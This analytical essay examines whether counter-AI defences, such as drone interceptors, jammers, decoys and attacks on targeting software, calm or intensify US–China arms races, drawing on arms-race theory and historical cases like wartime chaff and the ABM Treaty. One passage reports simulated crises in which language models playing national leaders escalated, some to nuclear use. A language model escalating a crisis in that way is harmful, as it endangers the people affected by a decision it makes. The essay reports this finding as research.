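The exercise closest to a contest between AI systems resembled a half-day workshop. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a meeting at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 between Army leaders and 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The scenario was a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could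 respond.

The players had to identify existing AI tools that would help the defenders. They also discussed the Army's mix of old and new networks, which makes any single tool hard to deploy. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

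The exercise provides little evidence about whether such tools would work. Many of the players came from companies that sell them, and the question presupposed that AI was the answer. The players also had to protect networks rather than disable the AI attacking them.

The Chinese essay of May 2025 recommends poisoning an opponent's data and deceiving its targeting software, but none of these exercises included either tactic. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* offers a thought experiment in which a warning system detects unusual fleet movements near a disputed strait and issues an automated alert. Other software repositions missile defences and proposes pre-emptive targets, and within minutes political leaders receive recommendations with confidence scores attached. Watson warns separately that cyberattacks could corrupt the data such systems depend on.

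The scenario is conceivable, but it provides no evidence of how likely it is. A war game could test part of it by giving some teams corrupted warnings and others accurate ones, then comparing how many teams in each group chose to strike first.

### What distance changes

Small drones need something to carry them across the strait. In the Yonaguni exercise, drone boats brought the swarm within range. Such boats give the defender a target that hardly exists in Ukraine, where pilots hide a few kilometres behind the front. One missile can stop 50 drones if it sinks the boat carrying them before they launch. The United States has the same transport problem, and CNAS suggested in 2024 that it consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before any war, but warned that the benefit had to be weighed against the geostrategic risk.

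Countermeasures are also hard to move. Most purpose-built counter-drone systems have too short a range for equipment on one island to protect the next. Ukraine can send interceptor crews to a threatened city by road, while American forces would have to ship interceptors hundreds of kilometres under attack.

Distance gives defenders more warning. Mindanao is over 1,600 kilometres from Hainan, the Chinese island from which the scripted drones took off. At 500 kilometres an hour the flight takes more than three hours, which leaves time for fighters to shoot down some of the drones if a sensor detects them over the sea.

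Taiwan's own defenders would be in a position closer to Ukraine's, since they could launch small drones from cities and forests at ships just offshore. But much of the fighting would be at sea, and the Atlantic Council argues for submarine drones. Jammers and microwave weapons would be almost useless against them because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

### Which conclusions survive

Some findings hold under almost any reasonable assumptions. When an attack exceeds a defence's fixed capacity, most of the excess gets through. Bases 160 kilometres apart need separate short-range defences, and American drones launched from outside Taiwan need much more range than most Ukrainian drones do.

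The estimates of how many weapons get through the defences, how many ships are damaged and who wins are much less certain. The organisers assumed that the 220-drone swarm on Yonaguni could reorganise itself. Microwave weapons seem to be the best defence against such a swarm, but CNAS expects China to shield some drones against them. The 2025 exercise also took place before Ukraine's rapid expansion of interceptor drones in 2026. Thousands of cheap interceptors could considerably increase the number of drones a base can stop, although each interceptor that needs a pilot can chase only one drone at a time.

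Since the designers choose the hit rates beforehand, a war game is mainly useful for showing how people respond to a situation and which assumptions matter. Repeating a game helps identify those assumptions. In CSIS's *Report Launch*, a public presentation of a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Mark Cancian explained that the researchers had run it 26 times. They fixed the level of escalation in some runs, let the players choose freely in others, and varied the assumptions in further runs. But if all 26 runs had used the same wrong estimate of how well jamming works, repeating the game would not have corrected the error.

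Hughes wanted his equations to be a simple model for "exploratory computations", as the Center for Maritime Strategy quotes him. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) used the model to compare forces of equal cost, on the grounds that nobody can know in advance how and where warships will fight.

War games can at least help testers decide what to measure. Based on the Yonaguni scenario, testers could launch 220 small drones at a real Marine air defence unit and count how many get through. Epirus's August 2025 demonstration of its Leonidas microwave weapon involved 61 drones.

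## Theories of how defences affect arms races

A Chinese planner would probably be alarmed if the United States bought the long-range drones that CNAS recommends. The extra defences are harder to judge, because a well-defended base is safer from a surprise attack and also a better place to launch one from. Political scientists have debated this problem for decades, mostly in relation to battleships and nuclear missiles.

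### When one state's protection alarms another

Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states often threaten other states when they try to protect themselves, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

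Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell the weapons apart | Arms races are likely, and a crisis gives both sides reason to strike first | The dilemma is mild, and peaceful states can usually live with each other's forces |
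| Others can tell the weapons apart | Aggression is possible, but its preparation gives a warning | The safest case |

Jervis thought that the top right cell came closest to most of history. Europe before 1914 looked more like the top left, largely because leaders expected a short and decisive war. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Nobody has seen a war between two armies with advanced AI, so American and Chinese leaders could be just as wrong about whether the technology favours attack or defence.

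Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends on two things. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the enemy spends on attacking forces, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which mainly affects crises. Ukraine's interceptor drones do well on cost, but that advantage could easily be temporary. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts concluded that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor buy and that peaceful states could stop racing. Jervis reported that further study cast doubt on this conclusion but did not settle the question.

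Jervis distinguished defensive weapons from offensive ones by asking whether they can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. A fort and a gun bolted to an airbase roof are both defensive by this test. A truck-mounted jammer is ambiguous, because it can travel with an advancing army. Jervis also held that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. By that standard, malicious code hidden in a rival's targeting software is offensive, even if its owner plans to use it only after being attacked.

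### Arming wisely and arming badly

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that an arms race can be the right choice for a state in real danger. The state should arm if a build-up is the best available way to protect itself, even at some risk of war. A build-up that suits the state's situation badly, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, makes it less safe and needlessly raises the risk of war.

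A review by Thomas Pankratz for the Austrian Ministry of Defence lists the cases Glaser examined, which include the German navy before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal. Glaser judged nearly all of these build-ups suboptimal. Pankratz objected that the cases involve great powers of similar strength, and that no such rivalry existed in 2004. This objection is weaker now because the rivalry between the United States and China is much closer to those Glaser examined.

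The result of the test depends on the kind of counter-AI. Cheap interceptors around American airbases look like sensible arming, because the bases are vulnerable and the interceptors cannot reach China. A programme to corrupt Chinese warning systems is more doubtful. It might help in a war, but if China discovered it, fear could drive China to take steps that leave both countries worse off.

The answer also depends on what China wants. According to Glaser (2024) in *Fear Factor*, the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state calls for more care because arming may feed its fears. American officials cannot be sure which kind of state China is. Defences that protect without threatening are attractive because they make sense in both cases.

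Poor information makes states more likely to arm suboptimally. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warned American policymakers to assess each new claim of a technology race calmly, because such fears had proved exaggerated and expensive in the nuclear competition. This mistake is especially likely with counter-AI, because much of the public evidence about Chinese capabilities consists of essays and parades.

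### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in a Quaker ambulance unit during the First World War, described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the speeds at which they grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms slows its build-up. The constant g represents a standing grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

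The race settles at a steady level if the product of the two countries' restraint, ab, exceeds the product of their reactions to each other, kl. If a = b = 0.6 and k = l = 0.5, then ab = 0.36 and kl = 0.25, so the race is stable. When one country adds 100 units, the other eventually adds 0.5/0.6 of that, or 83. The first then adds 69, and the responses shrink towards zero. If k and l are 0.7 instead, kl is 0.49 and the race grows without limit, because the second country responds to 100 units by adding 117, and the first then adds 136.

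Suppose x is American arms, y is Chinese arms, g = h = 1, and time is measured in years. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | k | l | American level | Chinese level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| American defences make the United States react less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| The same defences also make China react more | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| Both react strongly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 44 after ten years, still rising | 44 after ten years, still rising |

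A defence can change any of the coefficients. If it works, each additional Chinese drone worries American planners less, so k falls. If China sees the defence as cover for an American attack, l rises. The second and third rows of the table assume the same equipment and differ only in how China interprets it, but arms end up below the starting level in one and above it in the other.

Defences also change the restraint terms. Expensive interceptors raise a by using up money, while cheap ones lower it. Secret capabilities mostly affect the grievances g and h, because a country that cannot see what its rival has must arm against what it imagines the rival has.

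Slow reactions could upset a race that is otherwise stable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay τ to every reaction and find that the steady level holds only if

τ < π[(a+b) − √((a+b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

For the stable numbers above, the limit is about 1.43 years. With a longer delay, the lead would swing back and forth between the two countries by growing amounts. Another researcher, Hill, had earlier calculated a limit that was three times too high.

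If countries are slow to react only to their rival's arms, an arms race with ab > kl stays stable however long the delay. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but this depends on their assumption that each country is also slow to react to its own burden. A government usually knows its own budget long before it knows its rival's, so slow intelligence about Chinese jammers is less dangerous than their formula implies.

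The equations are also hard to test. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 as evidence for them, but that each side's arms industry could have produced the same growth without either side reacting to the other. Most surveys find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in spending data. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both openly became nuclear powers.

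Smith also points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable alone. American planners have to think about Russia as well as China, so a two-country calculation may overstate how stable the race is.

Some writers doubt that rivals react much to each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, found virtually no evidence that other countries answered American nuclear restraint with restraint. If the same holds for counter-AI, China would not slow down if the United States gave up a defence. But a rival that ignores restraint may still respond to a build-up, so the finding does not show that new defences are harmless.

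Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are most useful for identifying which reaction an argument depends on.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Whether a defence works may change as both sides invest more. In the simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

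In an invasion, a small army defending a long border leaves gaps. If both armies grow from a small size, the attacker can send more troops through those gaps. Once there are enough defenders to cover the whole border, further growth in both armies helps the defender more than the attacker.

In a simplified version of the cyber case, the number of flaws the attacker can use also rises and then falls as both sides get better at finding them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, which leaves the attacker an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) to use. If both sides find 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. At 50 percent it has 25. At 90 percent it has 9 again, because the defender has fixed 81 of the 90 flaws the attacker finds.

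Whether the advantage passes to the defender depends on its ability to repair the flaws it finds. That ability is doubtful for machine vision, because many attacks still work after adversarial training. If the defender could repair only half the flaws it found, the attacker would have about 10 usable flaws out of 100 when each side found 10 percent of them, 38 when each found 50 percent and 50 when each found 90 percent. The advantage would never pass to the defender. More research into fooling image models might therefore keep favouring the attacker, while more research into ordinary software security eventually favours the defender.

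Drone defence over land looks more like the invasion model, and Kyiv's dense defences perform better than Ukraine's national average. But dense defences help less at sea or on scattered Pacific islands, where defenders cannot close the gaps between bases.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to keep the peace. Their welfare falls as the advantage shifts towards attack, then partly recovers as it shifts further. So if attack now has a large advantage, small improvements in defence could leave both states worse off, and they would need larger improvements to become better off.

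### Could defences calm the competition?

Good defences may slow an arms race by making AI weapons such a poor investment that attackers eventually spend their money on something else. If a drone costs $50,000 and the defender stops 80 percent of them, each hit takes five drones on average and costs $250,000. The cost per hit rises to $500,000 if the defender stops 90 percent, and to $2.5 million if it stops 98 percent.

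A moderately good defence against drones may lead the attacker to buy more of them. A planner who must hit 100 targets needs 500 drones against a defence that stops 80 percent, and 1,000 against one that stops 90 percent. An excellent defence can make the drones pointless, but the rival may then switch to another weapon. When Ukraine became good at stopping propeller drones, Russia moved production to jet-powered ones. Russia was fighting a war and could hardly give up, whereas a country at peace might abandon the weapon. The argument that good defences discourage arms races is therefore probably stronger for the United States and China than Ukraine's experience suggests.

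Doubt about whether an attack would succeed could also restrain leaders. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist disputes the fear that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike possible by finding every hidden missile and submarine. He argues that AI also helps the side that is hiding, because it can produce deception on a large scale. If an attacker cannot tell which missile launchers are real, it cannot count on destroying them all, so it still faces the threat of retaliation.

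Doubt about whether an attack would work encourages leaders to be cautious, but doubt about whether their own forces would survive an enemy attack, or whether their warning systems are accurate, can encourage them to act early. Deception can also create false confidence, as Ukraine's wooden decoy rocket launchers did.

Geist's argument also assumes that the decision-maker is a person who can feel doubt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulated crises in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Those models are now old, and a simulation with no real deaths poorly reproduces the conditions a war cabinet faces. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that software will be cautious just because its information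 is unreliable.

The simplest argument is that a short-range defence threatens nobody. This seems right for equipment such as a microwave weapon with a range of one kilometre at an airbase in North Dakota, which cannot hurt China.

Defences are less likely to calm an arms race when they can move with an army. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences that covered the battlefield, although anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive. Around Taiwan, a laser on a Chinese landing ship could help an invasion by stopping the drones meant to fill the strait. American interceptors on Mindanao would protect the fighters that attack the Chinese fleet, and Beijing may find the interceptors just as threatening. Even fixed defences can free a state to attack elsewhere. Churchill wrote that in 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change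 their foreign policies once forts kept France out of Germany.

### Could defences speed it up?

Defences can push attackers towards weapons that are faster, more numerous and more autonomous. Jamming has made autonomy more useful in Ukraine, at least at ranges that control cables cannot reach. Smith describes an older race between measure and countermeasure, in which castle builders and makers of siege weapons improved their designs in response to each other.

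Some defences do not encourage autonomy. Guns and microwave weapons work on a drone whether a person or a program is flying it, so they mostly encourage attackers to build faster, better shielded drones in larger numbers. Deception may even discourage autonomy, because an army whose drones keep attacking inflatable tanks has good reason to keep a human watching the camera. A country that wants to avoid encouraging autonomous weapons could therefore spend more on decoys and interceptors and less on jammers, but jammers are cheap and effective enough that few generals would agree to this. Armies would also want some autonomy even if nobody jammed their drones.

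Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because great powers learn from them what works. They think this could make a great-power war more likely, depending partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. So far, planners have seen evidence for both in Ukraine.

A more serious worry is that the same tools can blind an enemy just before an attack. Electronic noise that protects a Chinese city from American drones could also hide the departure of an invasion fleet. The Chinese proposal to attack an enemy's AI does not distinguish between defensive and offensive uses, and SABER's purpose is also ambiguous. These tools therefore belong in the top row of Jervis's table.

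The best reply to this worry is that blinding has little value on its own, because the attacker has to exploit it before the other side repairs its systems or goes back to radios and human spotters. Jervis observed that states that can survive a surprise without disaster need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Backup sensors, spare networks and officers trained to work without AI would make a blinding attack less rewarding without threatening anyone. This may be the cheapest way to weaken the incentive to strike first.

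### Why secrecy tempts early use

An exploit for a flaw in an enemy's software is hard to use for deterrence. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and armies can display missiles to make their threats believable. If they reveal a software flaw as proof, the enemy will repair it and the exploit will no longer work.

Exploits also stop working over time. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that the enemy fixes the flaw by accident or in a routine update, an exploit has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year (0.95^12) and a 29 percent chance of lasting two. A commander who expects war soon may prefer to use it while it still works. The incentive to use an exploit early would be stronger for a pattern that fools a drone's vision model, because an update could defeat it within weeks.

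In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera argues that easy conquest causes secrecy, arms races and first-strike advantages. Exploits have to be secret to work, however easy conquest is, so a rival can only guess at a state's capabilities. If the rival overestimates them, it arms against a threat that does not exist, and the state cannot reassure it without opening its secret programmes to inspection.

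Commanders also have good reasons to wait. Using an exploit in a small crisis reveals it, so it will not be available in a major war. An exploit may also be supplying intelligence, which stops when someone uses it to cause damage. And a state can deter others through its reputation without revealing any particular exploit. China, for example, may be careful because it knows that the United States has skilled hackers. These reasons are strongest while war seems distant and weaken in a serious crisis, when the exploit is about to lose its value anyway and the other side may be considering using its own exploits for the same reason.

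### Nuclear warning and command

The most dangerous mistake would be to read an attack on ordinary military software as the start of a nuclear war. The Pentagon has made that mistake easier to make by planning to link all its forces in one network, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. According to Fujimoto and Benz, AI is central to the part of the plan that deals with interpreting incoming information, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. An enemy that corrupts the network to confuse American air defences might therefore affect nuclear forces without meaning to.

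A Chinese attack that made American early-warning data unreliable might be meant only to protect an invasion fleet. But American officers who saw their warnings fail during a war would have to ask whether nuclear missiles were coming next. A similar American attack would probably alarm China more, because China has fewer nuclear weapons and more reason to fear losing them. Arms control also weakened when the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

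Jervis argued that nuclear weapons make defence impossible but can have the same calming effect as a strong defence, provided that each side can retaliate after a first strike. Leaders with missiles hidden in submarines therefore have a strong reason not to panic and fire if their warning systems fail. Jervis added that submarine-based missiles cannot easily destroy one another, so each side can build them without threatening the other's. Anti-submarine weapons cause more alarm because they threaten the ability to retaliate.

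Counter-AI capabilities divide in a similar way. Decoys that protect mobile missile launchers from AI-assisted surveillance help a country retaliate and make both sides safer in a crisis. Attacks on warning sensors and nuclear communications make retaliation harder and a crisis more dangerous. A promise not to attack those systems would help only if attackers could tell them apart from the ordinary network. The American plan to join the two makes that harder.

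### Deterring each other by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to stabilise competition over AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI. If one country tried, others would sabotage its AI projects, first by covert means and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggest building data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

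*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes, and rejects, the argument for racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. In a payoff table for this argument, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

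Now suppose that a country which races alone is sabotaged with probability s, in which case its payoff is 1. Its average payoff is then 4 − 3s, which falls below the 3 it gets when neither country races once s exceeds one third. If its rival is racing, however, it still gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Neither country therefore gains by changing course on its own, whether both race or neither does. The threat of sabotage makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each country still has to trust the other to hold back.

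One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that mutual destruction threatens punishment after an attack, while the sabotage proposal asks a state to strike first, in peacetime, when it believes a rival is getting too close. The state must therefore know how close the rival is and judge when to act, and the rival has a strong incentive to hide its progress. Nobody has a test for dangerous AI models comparable to the one Fujimoto and Benz describe from a Cold War treaty, under which inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

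Analysts also disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They doubt that AI would give one country lasting dominance, since that country would also have to escape serious retaliation. But they note that mistaken fear of such dominance could be enough to start a war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise count preventive war among the risks of racing. A public doctrine of sabotage might add to this fear by leading each government to expect an attack on its data centres.

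Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of attack by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public commitments that it would damage its own interests to break, or limit what its systems can do. Patell and Guest admit that damage which seems serious today may seem trivial to a country that has become far more powerful, and that one government's promise may not bind the next. But if rivals are unsure whether the United States will become dominant, modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

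## Radar countermeasures and missile defence as historical cases

In theory, counter-AI tools would be secret and short-lived, and rivals would mistake some of them for preparations to attack. The closest historical parallels are the foil that blinded German radar in 1943, the missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972, and the drone wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

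### Foil strips and the fear of copying

Chaff, which the British codenamed "Window", is a cloud of thin metallic strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Strips of the right length for the radar's wavelength return strong echoes, and the operator cannot pick out the bombers among them. Britain and Germany both had the idea early in the Second World War, and each held back from using it for fear that the other would copy it, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

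Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Britain's official history of the campaign, describe a delay of about 16 months in using radar-jamming foil. The chiefs of staff approved the foil in April 1942, then withdrew permission when Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also blind the radar in British night fighters. The secret leaked that year. Airmen gossiped about the foil, a newspaper printed a cartoon inspired by it, and in October British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle. The delay still continued. When the air force finally wanted the foil in spring 1943, factories had made too little of it, in the wrong size, and the chiefs then decided to wait for the invasion of Sicily.

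In July 1943 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that dropping foil to confuse radar would have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones since April. Both air forces could use foil, so it favoured the one flying more bombers, which by then was Britain by a wide margin.

Bomber Command first used foil to jam German radar on the night of 24 July 1943, in the first of four raids on Hamburg that killed tens of thousands of people. Of 791 bombers, 12 (1.5 percent) failed to return, compared with 6.1 percent in the previous six heavy raids on the city. At the earlier rate, 48 would have been lost, so the foil saved about 36. Air Ministry staff estimated that it saved 78, roughly twice what their own percentages support.

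| Raids | Bombers sent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhr, March–July 1943, before the foil | 18,506 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 4.0% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July–18 November | 17,021 | 4.1% |
| Berlin, six raids in January 1944 | – | 6.1% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 795 | 11.9% |

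German defences began to adapt within three nights. Before Hamburg, controllers on the ground had used radar to guide each fighter to a single bomber. By the second raid they were broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and the pilots looked for targets themselves. On the third night the pilots probably made nearly a hundred interceptions. The fourth raid met violent thunderstorms, so German defences did not cause all of that night's losses.

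The British then jammed the German radio commentary, and the Germans raised the power of their transmitters. British operators also broadcast false instructions, which led most of the German fighters to land one night in November. By January 1944, six months after Hamburg, losses on raids against Berlin were higher than losses on the Ruhr raids had been before the foil. Longer flights over Germany explain part of the rise, and at Nuremberg the planners sent the bombers along a straight leg of nearly 400 kilometres in clear moonlit weather. But the foil also no longer protected the bombers as well as it had at Hamburg.

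The Germans changed to a method that depended less on their radar, so they did not need to repair it. Similarly, an army whose targeting software has been fooled could go back to human spotters.

The second is that fear of copying outweighed the temptation to use a secret before it lost its value. Cherwell's objection would apply to any two armies that build on the same public image-recognition model, because a pattern that hides one army's trucks from enemy drones may also hide enemy trucks from its own drones. Shared models could therefore make both sides hesitate, probably until one side saw, as in 1943, that it had much more to gain than the other.

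Chaff has remained useful for longer than most tricks against software probably will. It works because metal foil reflects radio waves, which no update can change, and aircraft and warships still carry it. Radar designers partly overcame it by measuring speed, since foil drifts with the wind and an aircraft does not. Ukraine's wooden decoy rocket launchers are more like chaff than adversarial patterns are, because a software update is less likely to defeat them.

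### The treaty that limited defence

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Critics argued that if one side built a missile defence, the other would fear for its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to get through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites of 100 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

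Supporters of the treaty could point to the multiple-warhead missile, which aims each of its warheads at a different target. The United States fielded its first in 1970, and officials justified it partly as a way to get through the defences around Moscow. If 200 single-warhead missiles attack a defence with 100 interceptors that never miss, 100 warheads get through. If each missile carries three warheads, 500 get through, and the defender would need 400 more interceptors to bring that number back to 100.

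Missiles with multiple warheads also made a first strike more attractive. A hundred missiles with three warheads each can target 300 silos, so the side that fires first can destroy more missiles than it uses. If missile defences caused the shift to these missiles, the defences indirectly made crises more dangerous.

Missile defences were at most one reason the United States and the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on their missiles. Military planners also wanted to hit more targets without buying more missiles. Both countries kept adding multiple warheads after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had all but removed the defences those warheads were supposed to defeat, and the number of warheads their missiles could deliver kept rising into the 1980s. Limiting defences did not stop the race in offensive weapons, although nobody can know how much faster it would have gone if both countries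 had built large missile defences.

### China's silos

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missile attack from smaller hostile states. China's arsenal stayed small for years afterwards and then grew quickly. According to *Paper Tigers*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, it went from 200–300 warheads to about 600 in six years, and more than 200 new silos were discovered in 2021. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, reports that China has about 400 intercontinental missiles and is working on multiple warheads.

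Beijing had reason to worry about American interceptors even though the United States had only about 44 long-range ones. Suppose that crews fire four at each warhead, so the shield can stop 11, and that China has 100 single-warhead missiles. If China fires first, 89 get through. If the United States first destroys 90 of the missiles on the ground, the shield can stop all ten that remain. A planner in Beijing could therefore see the interceptors as offensive, because they would be much more useful after an American first strike than against a Chinese one. If China had 400 missiles and an American first strike again destroyed 90 percent of them, 40 would survive and 29 would get through.

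Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that this explains the build-up, for four reasons:

- China did not expand its forces much after Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or after the treaty ended in 2002. American defences then improved slowly and in plain view, which does not fit a sudden surge.
- Silos are a poor answer to interceptors. Missiles that manoeuvre, carry decoys or approach from directions the radars do not cover would be more cost-effective, and Russia chose that route.
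- Senior Chinese experts were still describing the existing deterrent as largely credible shortly before foreign researchers found the silos.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. If American defences were to blame, the government had every reason to say so.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Reagan's programme never produced a working shield and China had much less money to spend in 2002. The second is sound for interceptors, but silos help a country survive a first strike, as Zhao accepts, and the arithmetic above suggests that Chinese planners had to consider interceptors and a first strike together. The last two reasons are the hardest to answer. Zhao's own explanation is political. He argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants a larger arsenal to change how the United States treats China, out of insecurity and ambition.

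Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, put more weight on American capabilities. They find in Chinese-language sources that strategists in China increasingly believe American non-nuclear weapons threaten their nuclear forces. CEPA goes further, calling American decisions the key driver of China's buildup and giving the Trump administration's planned missile shield as its example. That plan dates from 2025, so it cannot explain the silos that researchers found in 2021, though it may affect what China builds next.

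American defences probably added to China's fears without determining the size or timing of the build-up. They may have had a clearer effect on other weapons. Fravel and colleagues report that China is also relying on anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and electronic warfare that can target American missile defence to protect its ability to retaliate. In this case, American missile defence encouraged China to invest in attacking sensors and networks, which is close to what the PLA essays propose against AI.

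Missile defence differs from counter-AI in how much damage a failure does. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, so a missile defence that stops 90 percent of warheads still fails, while a military base can tolerate a defence that stops 90 percent of small drones. The speed of adaptation also differs, since China took well over a decade to expand its nuclear arsenal after 2002, while Russia moved much of its drone production to jet-powered models within months. A treaty on counter-AI would be much harder to enforce, because satellites can count interceptor sites and large radars but cannot detect corrupted training files.

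### Hiding and finding in the air

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, treat drones as continuing a contest that began with the radars and guided missiles of the 1960s. Since then, each side in an air war has usually been able to hit whatever it can see, so both attackers and defenders must find the enemy without being found. A radar reveals its position when it transmits to search the sky. An aircraft has nothing to hide behind and stands out against an empty background.

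A study of three wars found no support for the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, help weaker armies and make close combat obsolete.

In Libya, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, many of them to Russian-made air defences that the United Arab Emirates had given its opponents. The balance shifted when Turkey sent the government missile batteries and powerful jammers. In May 2020 the opponents' crews switched off their radars, tracked drones with cameras instead and shot down several, but by then they were losing the campaign.

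In northern Syria, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars, and struck the soldiers with drones and artillery. The Turkish forces abruptly lost much of this advantage when the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages.

Enthusiasts most often cite Azerbaijan's 2020 victory in Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan turned old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which showed Azerbaijan where to aim. Armenia later received better jammers and missiles, which made the drones less effective, but they were too few and came too late. Azerbaijan was also stronger, with a defence budget more than three times Armenia's. Azerbaijani special forces took the decisive town of Shusha by fighting through the streets in fog that kept the drones away.

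Some types of drone that failed in Libya and Syria succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh. Researchers attribute the difference to the skill of the crews and the equipment used with the drones. Armies that share the same AI models could likewise get very different results from them.

The study covers only large drones that fly at medium altitude and relies heavily on press reports. Within those limits, it has held up well. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), by the same authors, reaches the same conclusion about the first months of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2s did much less once Russia had organised its air defences.

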